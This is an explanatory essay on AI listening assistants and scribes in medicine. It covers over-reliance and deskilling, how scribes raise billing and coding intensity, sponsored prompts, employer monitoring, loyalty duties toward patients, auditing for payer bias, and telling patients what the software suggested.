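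*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone scored higher than they did. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis, found that combining people with AI tended to reduce performance when the AI was better than the person and improve it when the person was better. In medical imaging, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) concluded that using AI too little did more harm than relying on it too much.

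Medical Economics describes research showing that people often override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that highly trained experts do so most. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which clinicians' trust in an AI fell sharply after they saw it make errors, even though it was still performing as well as expected.

This helps explain why the clinicians at Penda left so much good red-alert advice unused. Telling practitioners to be more sceptical could make that problem worse. They need to know when the advice is likely to be wrong, which is much harder to teach than general caution.

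### Skill loss in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, AI can mark possible growths on the video while the doctor moves the camera through the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed when working without AI on real patients, before and after the centres introduced it.

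In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so AI may not have caused the whole decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the result. For example, the doctors may have been busier and more tired in the second period, when the study covered 1,382 procedures, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first.

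Even if AI was responsible, three months seems a short time to lose an established skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for the marks and searched the screen less carefully when none appeared. That would still endanger patients, but a habit of attention might recover quickly.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the research on skill loss inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which doctors' unaided performance neither improved nor declined. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

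Spotting growths on a video is also very different from questioning a patient. A doctor who uses live suggestions could forget which questions to ask, or could learn good questions from them. The drop in red alerts at Penda suggests that clinicians there were learning from AI Consult, but nobody tested them without the software.

Trainees could be at greater risk than experienced doctors. Greengrass uses the term "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a skill because AI always does the work. A before-and-after study like the one in Poland couldn't detect this, because a trainee who never had the skill shows no decline. Greengrass also warns of "mis-skilling", in which a practitioner learns an AI system's mistakes and repeats them even when working without it.

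### Is writing the note part of thinking about the case?

An AI scribe gives no advice, but it could still affect a doctor's judgement by taking over the writing. Ekstrom argues that doctors turn their observations into a coherent assessment as they write their notes. In the knee visit, a doctor who has to write down why the problem is osteoarthritis might notice that the fever doesn't fit, but may miss this if a fluent draft already gives that diagnosis.

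This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it, because the evaluations of scribes that Ekstrom examined didn't track practitioners' reasoning. Much note-writing, such as copying out a list of medicines, involves no reasoning, and typing during the visit can distract a doctor from thinking about what the patient is saying.

Greengrass distinguishes effort that serves no purpose, such as entering the same information twice, from effort that builds skill, such as comparing possible diagnoses. On this view, the effect of a scribe depends on which part of the note it writes. A hospital could have the software draft what the patient said and leave the assessment blank for the doctor. That would save less time, but the doctor would still do the part of the work where reasoning is most likely to happen.

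Clinicians report relief when a scribe lowers the mental effort of note-writing, but their relief can't show whether the scribe removed tedious work or some of the thinking. Participants in the study by Ong and colleagues also found their work easier when they were getting the answer wrong.

A recommendation such as "avoid ibuprofen" is a single claim that the doctor can agree or disagree with. A drafted note contains dozens of small choices about what to include, what to put first and how certain to sound. Few of them look like decisions, and the doctor can sign off the whole note without considering most of them. Ekstrom points out that a draft can leave things out or rearrange the story in ways that are easy to miss, and that neither error resembles an incorrect alert.

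Suppose a doctor says, "It's probably arthritis, but I'd like to rule out an infection," and the AI's draft note says "osteoarthritis". The doctor knows what they meant and may not notice the change, and the next doctor would then see a settled diagnosis. Greengrass describes the same danger in AI summaries for staff handovers, which can make a tentative diagnosis look firm if they leave out doubts and alternatives.

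In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations*, people acted as patients, and a scribe recorded one patient's mood as "euphoric" when it wasn't. In a psychiatric record, that word could lead a later reader to suspect mania. One clinician in the study thought occasional errors were useful because people would rely too much on a scribe that never made any.

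A hospital therefore can't use the experiments with flawed recommendations to estimate how often its doctors will accept a misleading draft. It could estimate this by giving them practice drafts with planted errors, especially if researchers also tested whether a misleading account changed the doctor's diagnosis.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The most popular proposal is for practitioners to record their own view before seeing the AI's. This lets them compare the two and could keep the opinions independent. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, which describes research on written cases, independence is valuable because people and AI make different mistakes and can correct each other's.

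Recording a view before seeing the AI's advice doesn't prevent over-reliance. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues always answered first, and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI contradicted. The order may not matter much for accuracy, since clinicians in one randomised comparison did about equally well whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own. Ortiz-Prado and Vasconez-Gonzalez recommend that students reason first, but describe the expected benefits as conceptual rather than established.

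The practitioner's view can also influence the AI, for better or worse, as *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports. This is a particular problem for a listening assistant, because it hears the doctor thinking aloud. If the doctor tells the patient "this looks like arthritis" and the assistant then suggests arthritis, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Writing the first impression where the assistant can't read it would be safer than saying it aloud.

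Delaying the AI's suggestions would give practitioners time to think, but no study cited here has tested how long the delay should be. Greengrass proposes inviting clinicians to give their own view first, and showing the AI's view immediately if they decline or ask for it. There would be no delay in an emergency such as a suspected stroke, or when the clinician hasn't noticed a dangerous test result. Penda's experience suggests that advice can also come too late, because its clinicians found it awkward to change a plan they had already explained. In an ordinary visit, the best time to show advice may be after the patient has told their story and before the clinician announces a plan.

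Showing uncertainty or evidence has had mixed results. Greengrass warns that a confidence score can falsely reassure people if it doesn't reflect missing information. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites studies in which added explanations did not change how much clinicians relied on the AI. Sources have a similar problem. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the AI's answer, and then compared what they did:

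| Who was right at first | Physician right in the end, with a source they judged supportive | Physician right in the end, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Only the physician | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians thought a source supported the AI's answer, they were much more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who already found an answer convincing might have judged its sources more generously. The sample of wrong answers was also small. Still, a vendor that adds sources to live suggestions should test whether they help physicians reject bad advice or just make all advice more persuasive.

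Regular practice without AI is a sensible precaution against skill loss, but there is no good evidence yet on how much is enough. It is most clearly useful for measuring skill, because a practitioner's results with the software on can't show whether their own skill has declined. Greengrass suggests comparing each clinician's unaided accuracy with their own earlier results, and keeping those results private so that clinicians can admit doubt without fearing for their jobs. Hospitals could do this with simulated cases, since switching off a helpful assistant during real visits would put patients at risk for the sake of the doctor's practice.

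## Whose interests does the assistant serve?

The hospital usually chooses and pays for a listening assistant, the doctor uses it, and the results affect the patient. American billing data suggest that AI scribes modestly raise what doctors charge, but the data don't show whether the extra charges are justified. There is much less evidence on whether employers or advertisers influence what an assistant suggests.

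### One low blood test

Suppose the patient in the knee visit mentions that she has been tired and takes ibuprofen most days. In a blood test from the spring, recorded in her chart, her haemoglobin (which carries oxygen in the blood) was slightly below the normal range. Ibuprofen can cause slow bleeding in the stomach, which would explain both the tiredness and the test result. But a single low reading may also mean nothing, and grief can make anyone tired.

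The assistant could say nothing, prompt the doctor to add a diagnosis of anaemia (too little haemoglobin), or prompt the doctor to repeat the blood test and ask about black stools. Such prompts are realistic, since ASPE, the planning office of the US health department, describes scribes that identify potential diagnoses and suggest medication orders and billing codes after a visit.

The two prompts affect each party differently:

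| | Adding the diagnosis | Repeating the test |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Possible follow-up, but also a label that may be wrong and perhaps a larger bill | A chance to find a bleed early, for the price of a blood test |
| Doctor | Support for a higher charge, and responsibility if the diagnosis is wrong | A few more minutes of work and a result to follow up |
| Hospital (deployer) | Possibly more income, and a risk that the insurer challenges it | A laboratory fee, if it runs the laboratory |
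| Insurer (payer) | Usually a higher claim, though some insurers earn more when members look sicker | The cost of the test, and perhaps a hospital stay avoided |
| Vendor | Evidence that its product pays for itself | Little to put in a sales pitch |

The doctor has interests too. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, an analysis of clinicians' comments about AI scribes, found that many valued them for complete notes, coding help, and wording that meets payment rules.

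Which prompt appears depends on what the developer tells the software to maximise. Suppose it scores each prompt like this:

score = value to the patient + w × value to the hospital

The weight w is how much the hospital's income counts. Suppose, in made-up units, that the repeat test is worth 10 to the patient and 2 to the hospital, and the diagnosis is worth 1 to the patient and 12 to the hospital. The test scores higher when w is 0, by 10 to 1, but the diagnosis scores higher when w is 1, by 13 to 12. The ranking changes at w = 0.9, although nothing about the patient has changed. An assistant designed mainly to save the doctor's time would subtract points for every interruption and might show neither prompt.

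Nobody has to choose w deliberately. If a vendor adjusts its software using records of which suggestions led to paid claims, the software will learn to favour billable suggestions. If the vendor uses records of which suggestions doctors accepted, the software will learn to favour the kind doctors accept, which may be those that take the least effort.

### Who gains from an extra diagnosis?

Payment rules determine who profits. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, compare two American payment systems. Under fee-for-service, the insurer pays for each visit or procedure, and a more detailed note can justify a more expensive billing code, in which case the doctor or hospital gains and the insurer loses.

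Under Medicare Advantage, private insurers run health plans for older and disabled people, and the government pays them a fixed amount per member, adjusted for how sick the member appears to be. More recorded diagnoses can therefore bring the insurer more money. The doctor gains only if the contract with the insurer gives the doctor a share of that money. At 61, the knee patient is probably too young for Medicare. If she joins a Medicare Advantage plan at 65, her insurer may go from questioning her diagnoses to looking for more of them.

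Vendors have noticed that they can sell scribes as a way to raise revenue. Dai and colleagues point to a July 2025 funding announcement in which Ambience Healthcare promoted its scribe as a product that "drives revenue-cycle performance". Doximity gives away a basic scribe, so companies that charge for theirs need to offer more than a transcript, and help with coding is an obvious candidate.

### Do AI scribes raise bills?

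The best evidence comes from the University of California, San Francisco. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians, 698 of whom adopted an AI scribe. They measured productivity in relative value units, the points Medicare uses to set the price of each service. As in the five-system study of working time, they compared the change among adopters with the change among the other physicians.

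Adopters billed 1.81 more units a week (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75) and had 0.80 more visits, increases that UCSF gives as 5.8% and 2.8%. By those figures, adopters billed about 3% more per visit (1.058 ÷ 1.028 = 1.029), so roughly half of the gain came from more visits and half from billing more for each one.

At Medicare's 2025 rates, the extra units are worth $3,044 per physician a year. Figures from individual customers are much higher. Axios cites a case study in which the scribe Suki brought in as much as $1,000 more per provider each month. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider each month. Results like these make good publicity, so they are probably a poor guide to what a typical hospital would earn.

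Insurers were no more likely to deny adopters' claims, but a denial rate measures whether insurers paid, not whether the codes were right. A thorough note makes a claim harder to refuse even when the code is wrong. An insurer might well pay a claim that lists anaemia for the knee patient, since her chart does contain a low reading. The study therefore doesn't establish that scribes can raise income "without compromising billing integrity", as an accompanying editorial concluded (quoted in Becker's Physician Leadership's *AI scribes boost RVUs, but may increase costs*).

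Holmgren and colleagues call for research on whether the increase reflects more services, more accurate coding, or upcoding (billing for more than the visit justifies). They studied one health system, where physicians chose whether to use the scribe.

### Six health systems without a comparison group

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*, published in March 2026, covers six large health systems that had announced they were adopting AI scribes. Coding intensity, meaning how severe or complex the billed diagnoses and visits are, rose in all six between 2018 and 2024. Outpatient visits have five billing levels, and the researchers counted the top two as high intensity.

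For new patients, the share of high-intensity visits rose from 51.3% to 64.8% at one system and from 60.5% to 80.0% at another. For established patients, it rose by 7 to 12 percentage points.

This is weak evidence about scribes because the study had no comparison group and covered a period that began years before most doctors could use a scribe. In 2021, a change to the national coding rules put more weight on the difficulty of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent, and less on the recorded history and examination. Trilliant's own earlier research also found that, nationally, the share of visits in physicians' offices billed at the second-highest level for established patients grew from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. Scribes may have added to that trend in the six systems, but this study can't show by how much.

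Trilliant thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to bill too little. It argues that fraud would have required a conspiracy among software companies or among physicians at unrelated health systems. That may be right about fraud, but a shared bias could make hospitals' bills rise together without a conspiracy, if hospitals with similar incentives bought similar software and chose similar settings.

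Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, says in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that Trilliant's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems. The company's benign explanation for the increased coding intensity suits those customers.

### The insurers' evidence

In the other March 2026 study, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital stays paid for by Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association partly owns their employer, Blue Health Intelligence, according to BenefitsPRO (2026). The association's member insurers pay less if hospitals code less aggressively.

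The researchers found that the share of stays coded as complex rose by 13.1 percentage points in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and by 4.2 points in the rest. Diagnoses of anaemia caused by blood loss around childbirth rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity stays in hospitals where this diagnosis was growing fast. Blood transfusions, which often treat the condition, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

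Some of that increase could be overdue, because the fast-growing hospitals started well below the others' rate of 7.9% and may have been missing real cases. But they finished well above the others, which reached only 8.2%, and catching up doesn't explain the excess. Transfusions are also an incomplete measure of treatment, because doctors often treat milder anaemia with iron.

The most persuasive part of the report is an audit of patients' charts. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays with the diagnosis rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. An insurer's own obstetrician reviewed cases and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This is good evidence of overdiagnosis in that system's records, but the insurer picked an extreme case and did the review itself.

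The link to listening assistants is much weaker. The report shows that coding rose while hospitals were adopting AI, and it lists press releases about purchases. DHInsights' *Is AI-driven coding fueling a rise in healthcare costs?* (2026) cautions that many questions about the research remain unanswered. A coding tool could also find anaemia in laboratory results without any audio from the consultation.

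The association's cost estimates vary with what it counts. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* puts the spending that "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding at about $2.3 billion, of which $663 million is for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. A September analysis put the extra cost to its member insurers at $942 million from 2023 to 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) reports that about 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses, some of which software can find in a single laboratory value, such as the knee patient's low reading.

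Even the association's head of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, who considered upcoding more likely, told reporters that "there may be an element of correct coding there" (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

### Were the old bills too low?

Hospitals and vendors argue that the higher bills correct earlier underbilling. Dai and colleagues agree that under-documentation is common, because busy clinicians leave out long-standing conditions and understate how difficult a decision was. Oakes adds that some doctors may have billed too little for fear of breaking the law against false claims. The American Hospital Association also attributes the higher bills to an ageing population and the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in a standard measure of how sick hospital patients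 are. That could explain some of the growth in complex stays, but it is unlikely to explain an eightfold rise in one diagnosis at one hospital system.

Insurers reply that they are paying more for the same care. Oakes thinks the new codes are probably more accurate, but she partly agrees with the insurers. Her example is a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130, although the patient has the same conversation and gets the same treatment.

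Both sides can therefore be right. If the knee patient has anaemia, the code is accurate, but it does nothing for her health if nobody looks for the cause. She may also pay the extra $30 herself if her insurance makes her pay the first few thousand dollars of her care each year. Employers, workers and taxpayers pay much of the rest through premiums and public programmes.

The two sides seem to disagree less about the facts in private. Trang (2026), writing for STAT News, quotes Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute describing a meeting where investors, insurers and providers all accepted that scribes were increasing coding intensity. Her account is useful because hospitals had little reason to admit this, but it is one person's description of a private discussion, and the participants could have been relying on the same incomplete data.

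### How insurers are responding

Nearly 70% of health insurers in a PwC survey ranked AI documentation and coding among the top three trends pushing up costs (Olsen, 2026, *Health plans say AI is pushing healthcare costs higher*). Some insurers have already started paying less. Dai and colleagues report that in October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for the two most expensive visit levels by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher one. An Aetna plan has introduced similar reviews.

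The hospital association objects that some insurers cut payments without reading the records, so doctors must appeal to get paid for work they have done. It also accuses insurers of hypocrisy for exaggerating diagnoses when that suited them. Trilliant mentions that Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million to settle allegations of fraudulent coding in Medicare Advantage.

Dai and colleagues expect the gains from more detailed notes to fade as insurers and the government lower their rates. A small clinic that never bought an AI scribe could then lose money, because the lower rates would apply to its less detailed notes too. A hospital may feel it needs the software just to maintain its income. Mehmet Oz, who runs the US Medicare agency, expects AI to "turbocharge" billing in the short term but save money later, according to Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering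 them, Oz says*.

This contest could change the prompt, but the change might not help the knee patient. A hospital that fears an audit might have the assistant require a second blood test before anyone records anaemia, which would be good for her. Or it might have the assistant write a longer justification for the diagnosis, which would help only the claim.

### When a drug company pays for the prompt

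Advertising adds a party that has no role in the consultation. Practice Fusion, an American company, is a clear warning. For years it gave doctors free software for patient records and earned money from advertising. In January 2020, it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations by the US Department of Justice. The company admitted taking payments from an opioid manufacturer in return for prompts in the records about treating pain. The manufacturer had helped design the prompts to sell more opioids.

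Doctors had little chance of noticing the sponsor's influence. Asking a patient about pain is good medicine, and a prompt to do so looks the same whether a medical society or a drug company wanted it there. The sponsor influenced which problem the software raised, how often, and which treatments it listed. In the knee visit, a company that sells iron infusions could benefit from a prompt that was accurate about anaemia but never mentioned stopping the ibuprofen.

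OpenEvidence, a medical search tool for doctors that also relies on advertising, now offers Visits, an assistant for the consultation itself. According to the announcement, Visits transcribes the conversation, drafts the note and adds current research and guidelines to the doctor's assessment and plan. It is free to verified health professionals in the United States, so a doctor can start using it without a hospital buying it, and perhaps without anyone at the hospital reviewing it.

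A company can take advertising revenue without letting advertisers influence its answers, and one that markets itself as a source of trustworthy evidence has a strong reason to do so. But no independent test appears to have compared OpenEvidence's answers on drugs whose makers advertise with its answers on similar drugs whose makers don't. Until someone does that, outsiders can't tell whether advertisers influence the answers.

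Such a test would need to cover more than false statements, because advertisers could also benefit if the software cites favorable studies first, leaves out a cheaper drug, or shows an advertisement next to an unbiased answer. Sources deserve particular attention, because the physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues were more likely to accept wrong advice when they thought a source supported it.

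### When the employer listens to the doctor

A recording of a consultation also shows how the professional works. A hospital could use it to measure how often a doctor interrupts patients, check whether the doctor performed an examination listed in the note, or count how many of the assistant's prompts the doctor ignores. Vendors may also want recordings to train their models, which mainly raises a question of consent.

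Some monitoring would help patients. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare the audio with the signed note, to catch notes that doctors or software have padded to support a higher bill. If a doctor signs a note reporting a normal hip examination that never took place, the recording may be the only evidence that the note is false.

Monitoring can also make advice hard to refuse. Suppose the hospital's managers can see that the knee doctor rejects 80% of prompts to add a diagnosis, while colleagues reject 40%. The doctor may just be more careful. But after a meeting about "missed documentation", accepting the next anaemia prompt becomes the easy choice. Coaching and ranking seem to have made Penda's clinicians act on more red alerts, and the same methods would presumably work for prompts that mainly raise income.

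There is little published research on how many employers use data from listening assistants this way. A hospital could reduce the risk by letting a small safety team audit the recordings, while keeping both the recordings and the acceptance rates from the people who set pay and targets. Doctors would need to know about this arrangement, because those who suspect the microphone is there for management's benefit may speak less frankly to patients.

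### An assistant the patient brings

The patient could also bring her own assistant, such as a phone app that records the visit or a chatbot that reads the note afterwards. Before the appointment, it might suggest that she mention her tiredness, and during the appointment, that she ask whether ibuprofen could be the cause. Afterwards, it could compare her recording with the note and find that the doctor never mentioned the anaemia listed there. If the hospital's vendor deletes its audio, hers may be the only recording left.

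This would give her some of the influence she lacks over the hospital's choice of product. But her assistant may not have access to the old blood test or to what the doctor felt when examining her knee, so it could raise false alarms that use up a short appointment. Its maker also has interests, and a free app might be funded by advertising. If her son installed it and reads the summaries, it may serve him as much as her.

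Having both the hospital's assistant and the patient's in the room could also turn the visit into a negotiation. The hospital's assistant might propose a diagnosis, the patient's might challenge it, and the doctor would spend the visit dealing with both. Patients who are confident with technology and speak the local language well would probably gain the most from having their own assistant. Hospitals therefore can't rely on patients' assistants to make up for the faults of the hospital's.

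### To whom should the assistant be loyal?

One answer is that the assistant should serve the practitioner, who already owes the patient a professional duty. This keeps responsibility clear. The doctor has information the software lacks, holds a licence that a regulator can take away, and can reject a bad suggestion from the software. Giving the software its own duty to the patient might encourage doctors to leave ethical judgments to it.

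The arrangement depends on the doctor noticing when the prompts are biased. In the knee visit, the doctor can judge whether anaemia is plausible but can't see the prompt about black stools that the software ranked second. The arrangement also doesn't check the doctor's own interests. A doctor whose pay depends on billing might welcome the diagnosis, and one running late might switch both prompts off.

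A second answer is that the assistant's maker should owe a duty directly to the patient. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's sensitive data should be "information fiduciaries", with obligations like those of doctors and lawyers. His argument is stronger than usual here, because the patient says things in front of the microphone that she would tell few other people, and she did not choose the product and cannot easily judge it. Under this duty, the assistant in the knee visit should clearly favour the repeat test over the premature diagnosis.

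The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen have objected that a company can't be loyal to its users if its profits depend on acting against them, since its directors answer to shareholders. With a listening assistant, the patient usually isn't even the vendor's customer. If vendors had a duty of loyalty but were still paid by the same customers, the duty could end up changing only their privacy policies.

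Loyalty to the patient would also need limits. She might want the note to make her knee sound worse so that her insurer pays for a scan. A loyal assistant could remind the doctor to record every symptom that supports the scan, but it shouldn't invent one. The insurer has a legitimate interest in an accurate claim. The patient's wishes can also differ from her interests. For example, she may be tired of needles and prefer not to have the blood test. The assistant should then support a conversation about the test rather than keep pressing for it.

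The third answer is to let the deployer configure the assistant within limits the deployer can't change. A hospital has good reasons to adjust the prompts, such as matching them to the tests its laboratory offers. Some developers of general-purpose AI already use this structure. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows businesses to restrict and customise the model, but not to turn it against its users' basic interests. In a clinic, though, the user is usually the doctor, so the rule would have to explicitly cover patients to protect them.

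For the knee visit, suitable limits might bar the assistant from proposing a diagnosis without showing its evidence, hiding a safety concern because raising it earns no money, or letting a sponsor or the patient's type of insurance affect medical advice. Under the first limit, the assistant would have to show that its anaemia prompt rests on one old reading. The second would keep the question about black stools on the screen.

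Fixed limits are better at stopping crude abuses than at stopping small biases. A hospital could obey all three limits and still set a very low threshold for diagnosis prompts and a fairly high one for everything else. Even so, setting fixed limits looks like the most practical of the three approaches, if the limits protect the patient and somebody outside the hospital's finance department checks them. It turns much of a duty to the patient into rules that a hospital can write into a contract and an auditor can test.

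### Changing only the payer

An auditor can look for hidden influence by keeping the conversation fixed and changing one fact that shouldn't matter. For the knee visit, the auditor would replay the same recording and chart with commercial insurance and with Medicare Advantage. The patient's age would also have to stay the same, so it would be best to make her 66 in both versions. If the anaemia prompt appears more often with one insurer, the insurer is affecting the advice.

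Language models can give different answers to the same input, so one pair of runs is weak evidence. Suppose the auditor tests 200 different conversations, each with both types of insurance. In 166 of them, the type of insurance doesn't change whether the assistant proposes an extra diagnosis. In 26, the proposal appears only with Medicare Advantage, and in eight, only with commercial insurance. If the type of insurance had no effect, the 34 conversations that differed should split about evenly. A split at least as uneven as 26 to eight would happen by chance about three times in 1,000.

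The same method can test for a sponsor's influence. The auditor could tell the software that the maker of an iron infusion sponsors it, then name the maker of a different drug, then name nobody, and count how often each treatment appears. But if the influence comes through the vendor's private instructions or the software's training data, the auditor can't remove it by editing the chart. The vendor would have to supply a version without that influence, or a regulator would have to require one.

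Some differences in what the assistant says for different insurers are legitimate. If one insurer covers a test and the other doesn't, the doctor may need to know before ordering it. The auditor should therefore separate advice about what the patient might need from information about what her insurance will pay for, and expect only the insurance information to change.

The audit would also miss an assistant that pushes unnecessary diagnoses on every patient, because such an assistant would treat all insurers alike. To catch this, clinicians who don't know what the assistant proposed could review the same conversations and list the prompts they would have wanted. The assistant is biased if it suggests anaemia far more often than they do and asks about bleeding far less often.

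No one appears to have published an audit of this kind for a listening assistant. The practical obstacles look modest, since Fox and colleagues have already replayed recorded consultations to commercial scribes and checked hundreds of notes at little cost. A hospital could refuse to buy the product unless the vendor permits such tests. It should test the version its doctors use, with its own templates and settings, because the hospital may have introduced the bias itself.

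## Should the client be told what the assistant suggested?

Clients should know if an assistant advises their practitioner, and practitioners should mention a particular suggestion when it could reasonably change the client's decision. In experiments, people trust doctors slightly less after learning that they use AI, so disclosure may reduce clients' trust. Texas requires doctors to tell patients about AI they use for diagnosis, but California's main disclosure rule doesn't cover advice that only the doctor sees.

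### What a sign at reception leaves out

Suppose the clinic in the knee visit has a sign at reception that reads, "We use AI to help your doctor take notes." The patient learns from it that software will listen to the visit and draft her record, but not that the software may also advise the doctor on what to ask and prescribe.

Listening, drafting and advising need separate disclosures because a patient can respond differently to each. If she knows the software is listening, she can object to the recording or keep some things to herself. If she knows it drafted the record, she has a good reason to read the note, and she may be the only person besides the doctor who could notice that it leaves out a symptom she mentioned, such as stomach trouble. If she knows it gave advice, she can ask what it suggested and whether the doctor agreed.

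Recording laws often require a clinic to disclose that an assistant is listening, and a clinic that has put up a sign may feel it has told patients enough. The sign can also go out of date. A hospital that turned on Abridge's live suggestions in 2026 could have kept the same microphones and sign. A patient who had agreed to note-taking software a year earlier would reasonably assume it still only took notes.

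A general notice covering both drafting and advice takes almost no effort, so clinics have little reason to leave either out. It is harder to decide when a doctor should mention a particular suggestion.

### Why the source of advice can matter

The argument for telling the patient starts from informed consent:

1. A patient's consent to treatment requires the information that is material to her decision.
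2. It can be material that software proposed the treatment, or that the doctor rejected what the software proposed.
3. When it is material, the doctor should therefore disclose it.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court decided that a risk of treatment is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor should know that this particular patient would. The case was about the dangers of a vaginal birth, so applying the test to the source of a doctor's advice would extend it.

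Critics object to that step. Doctors consult textbooks, calculators and colleagues all day without reporting it, and few patients mind. Patients need to know the reasons for a treatment, its risks and the alternatives to make a decision. If the doctor has checked a suggestion and can defend it, its source hardly matters. The philosopher Joshua Hatherley, writing in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2025, argues that clinicians have no general duty to disclose their use of medical AI. He also warns that mandatory disclosure could help people avoid accountability for harm, since they could say that the patient knew about the software.

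The comparison with textbooks holds for many suggestions, but every reader of a textbook gets the same page, and doctors know roughly how far to trust it. A listening assistant produces advice for one patient, from a transcript that may contain errors, under settings the hospital chose. The patient also cannot assume that the doctor has caught the assistant's mistakes, because doctors sometimes give up a correct answer when the AI contradicts it.

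The comparison with colleagues supports disclosure in some cases. If a surgeon had sat in on the knee visit and advised an operation, the patient would expect to hear about it even if her doctor disagreed. Doctors could treat software the same way and mention any suggestion the patient would expect to hear about if a colleague in the room had made it. Most prompts would not meet that standard, so the doctor would not need to mention them.

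### Followed, overruled and sponsored advice

Suppose the assistant prompts the doctor to ask about stomach trouble, the patient describes some, and the doctor recommends paracetamol instead of ibuprofen. The patient needs to know that ibuprofen could make her stomach bleed, and the doctor can explain that without mentioning the assistant. Knowing that the assistant suggested the question wouldn't help her choose between the drugs.

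It would be different if the assistant suggested a diagnosis of a rare joint disease that the doctor had never treated, and a drug for it. A doctor who can't explain the choice beyond what the screen shows is asking the patient to rely on the software's judgement. The patient should know that before she agrees, and the doctor should probably call a specialist too.

Overruled advice can matter more than advice the doctor follows, because it may include an option the patient would otherwise never hear about. Suppose the assistant recommends drawing fluid from the knee to check for infection, and the doctor thinks infection is unlikely. An untreated joint infection can do permanent damage within days, so a reasonable patient might want the test. The doctor can tell her that the test is an option, explain why they would wait, and list the symptoms that should bring her back. She then has what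 she needs to decide, whether or not the doctor mentions the assistant. But if she asks what the assistant recommended, the doctor should answer truthfully.

Reporting every overruled suggestion would do harm, because many could be false alarms that would lead some patients to worry or ask for tests they don't need. The doctor needn't discuss a suggestion based on an obvious mishearing. But if the software might have misheard the name of a patient's blood thinner, asking her to confirm it may be the quickest way to find out.

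Sponsored advice is material even when the doctor agrees with it, because money may have determined which treatment appeared on the screen. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that a doctor seeking consent must disclose personal research or financial interests that may affect their medical judgement. The knee doctor, though, has no financial interest in iron infusions and may not know that their manufacturer paid the vendor. The vendor would have to tell the doctor before the doctor could tell the patient. Even then, the patient could not tell how far the payment had distorted the advice, so keeping sponsors out of medical advice would protect her better than disclosure.

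### How disclosure changes trust

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements were alike except that some mentioned that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5:

| AI use mentioned | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to make an appointment |
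|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.80 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.82 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.58 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 3.15 |

Every kind of AI use lowered every rating by a statistically significant amount. Even the largest effects, on willingness to make an appointment, were small. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 61% chance that a random person who saw no mention of AI would be more willing to make an appointment than one who saw that AI was used for treatment. If the mention had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

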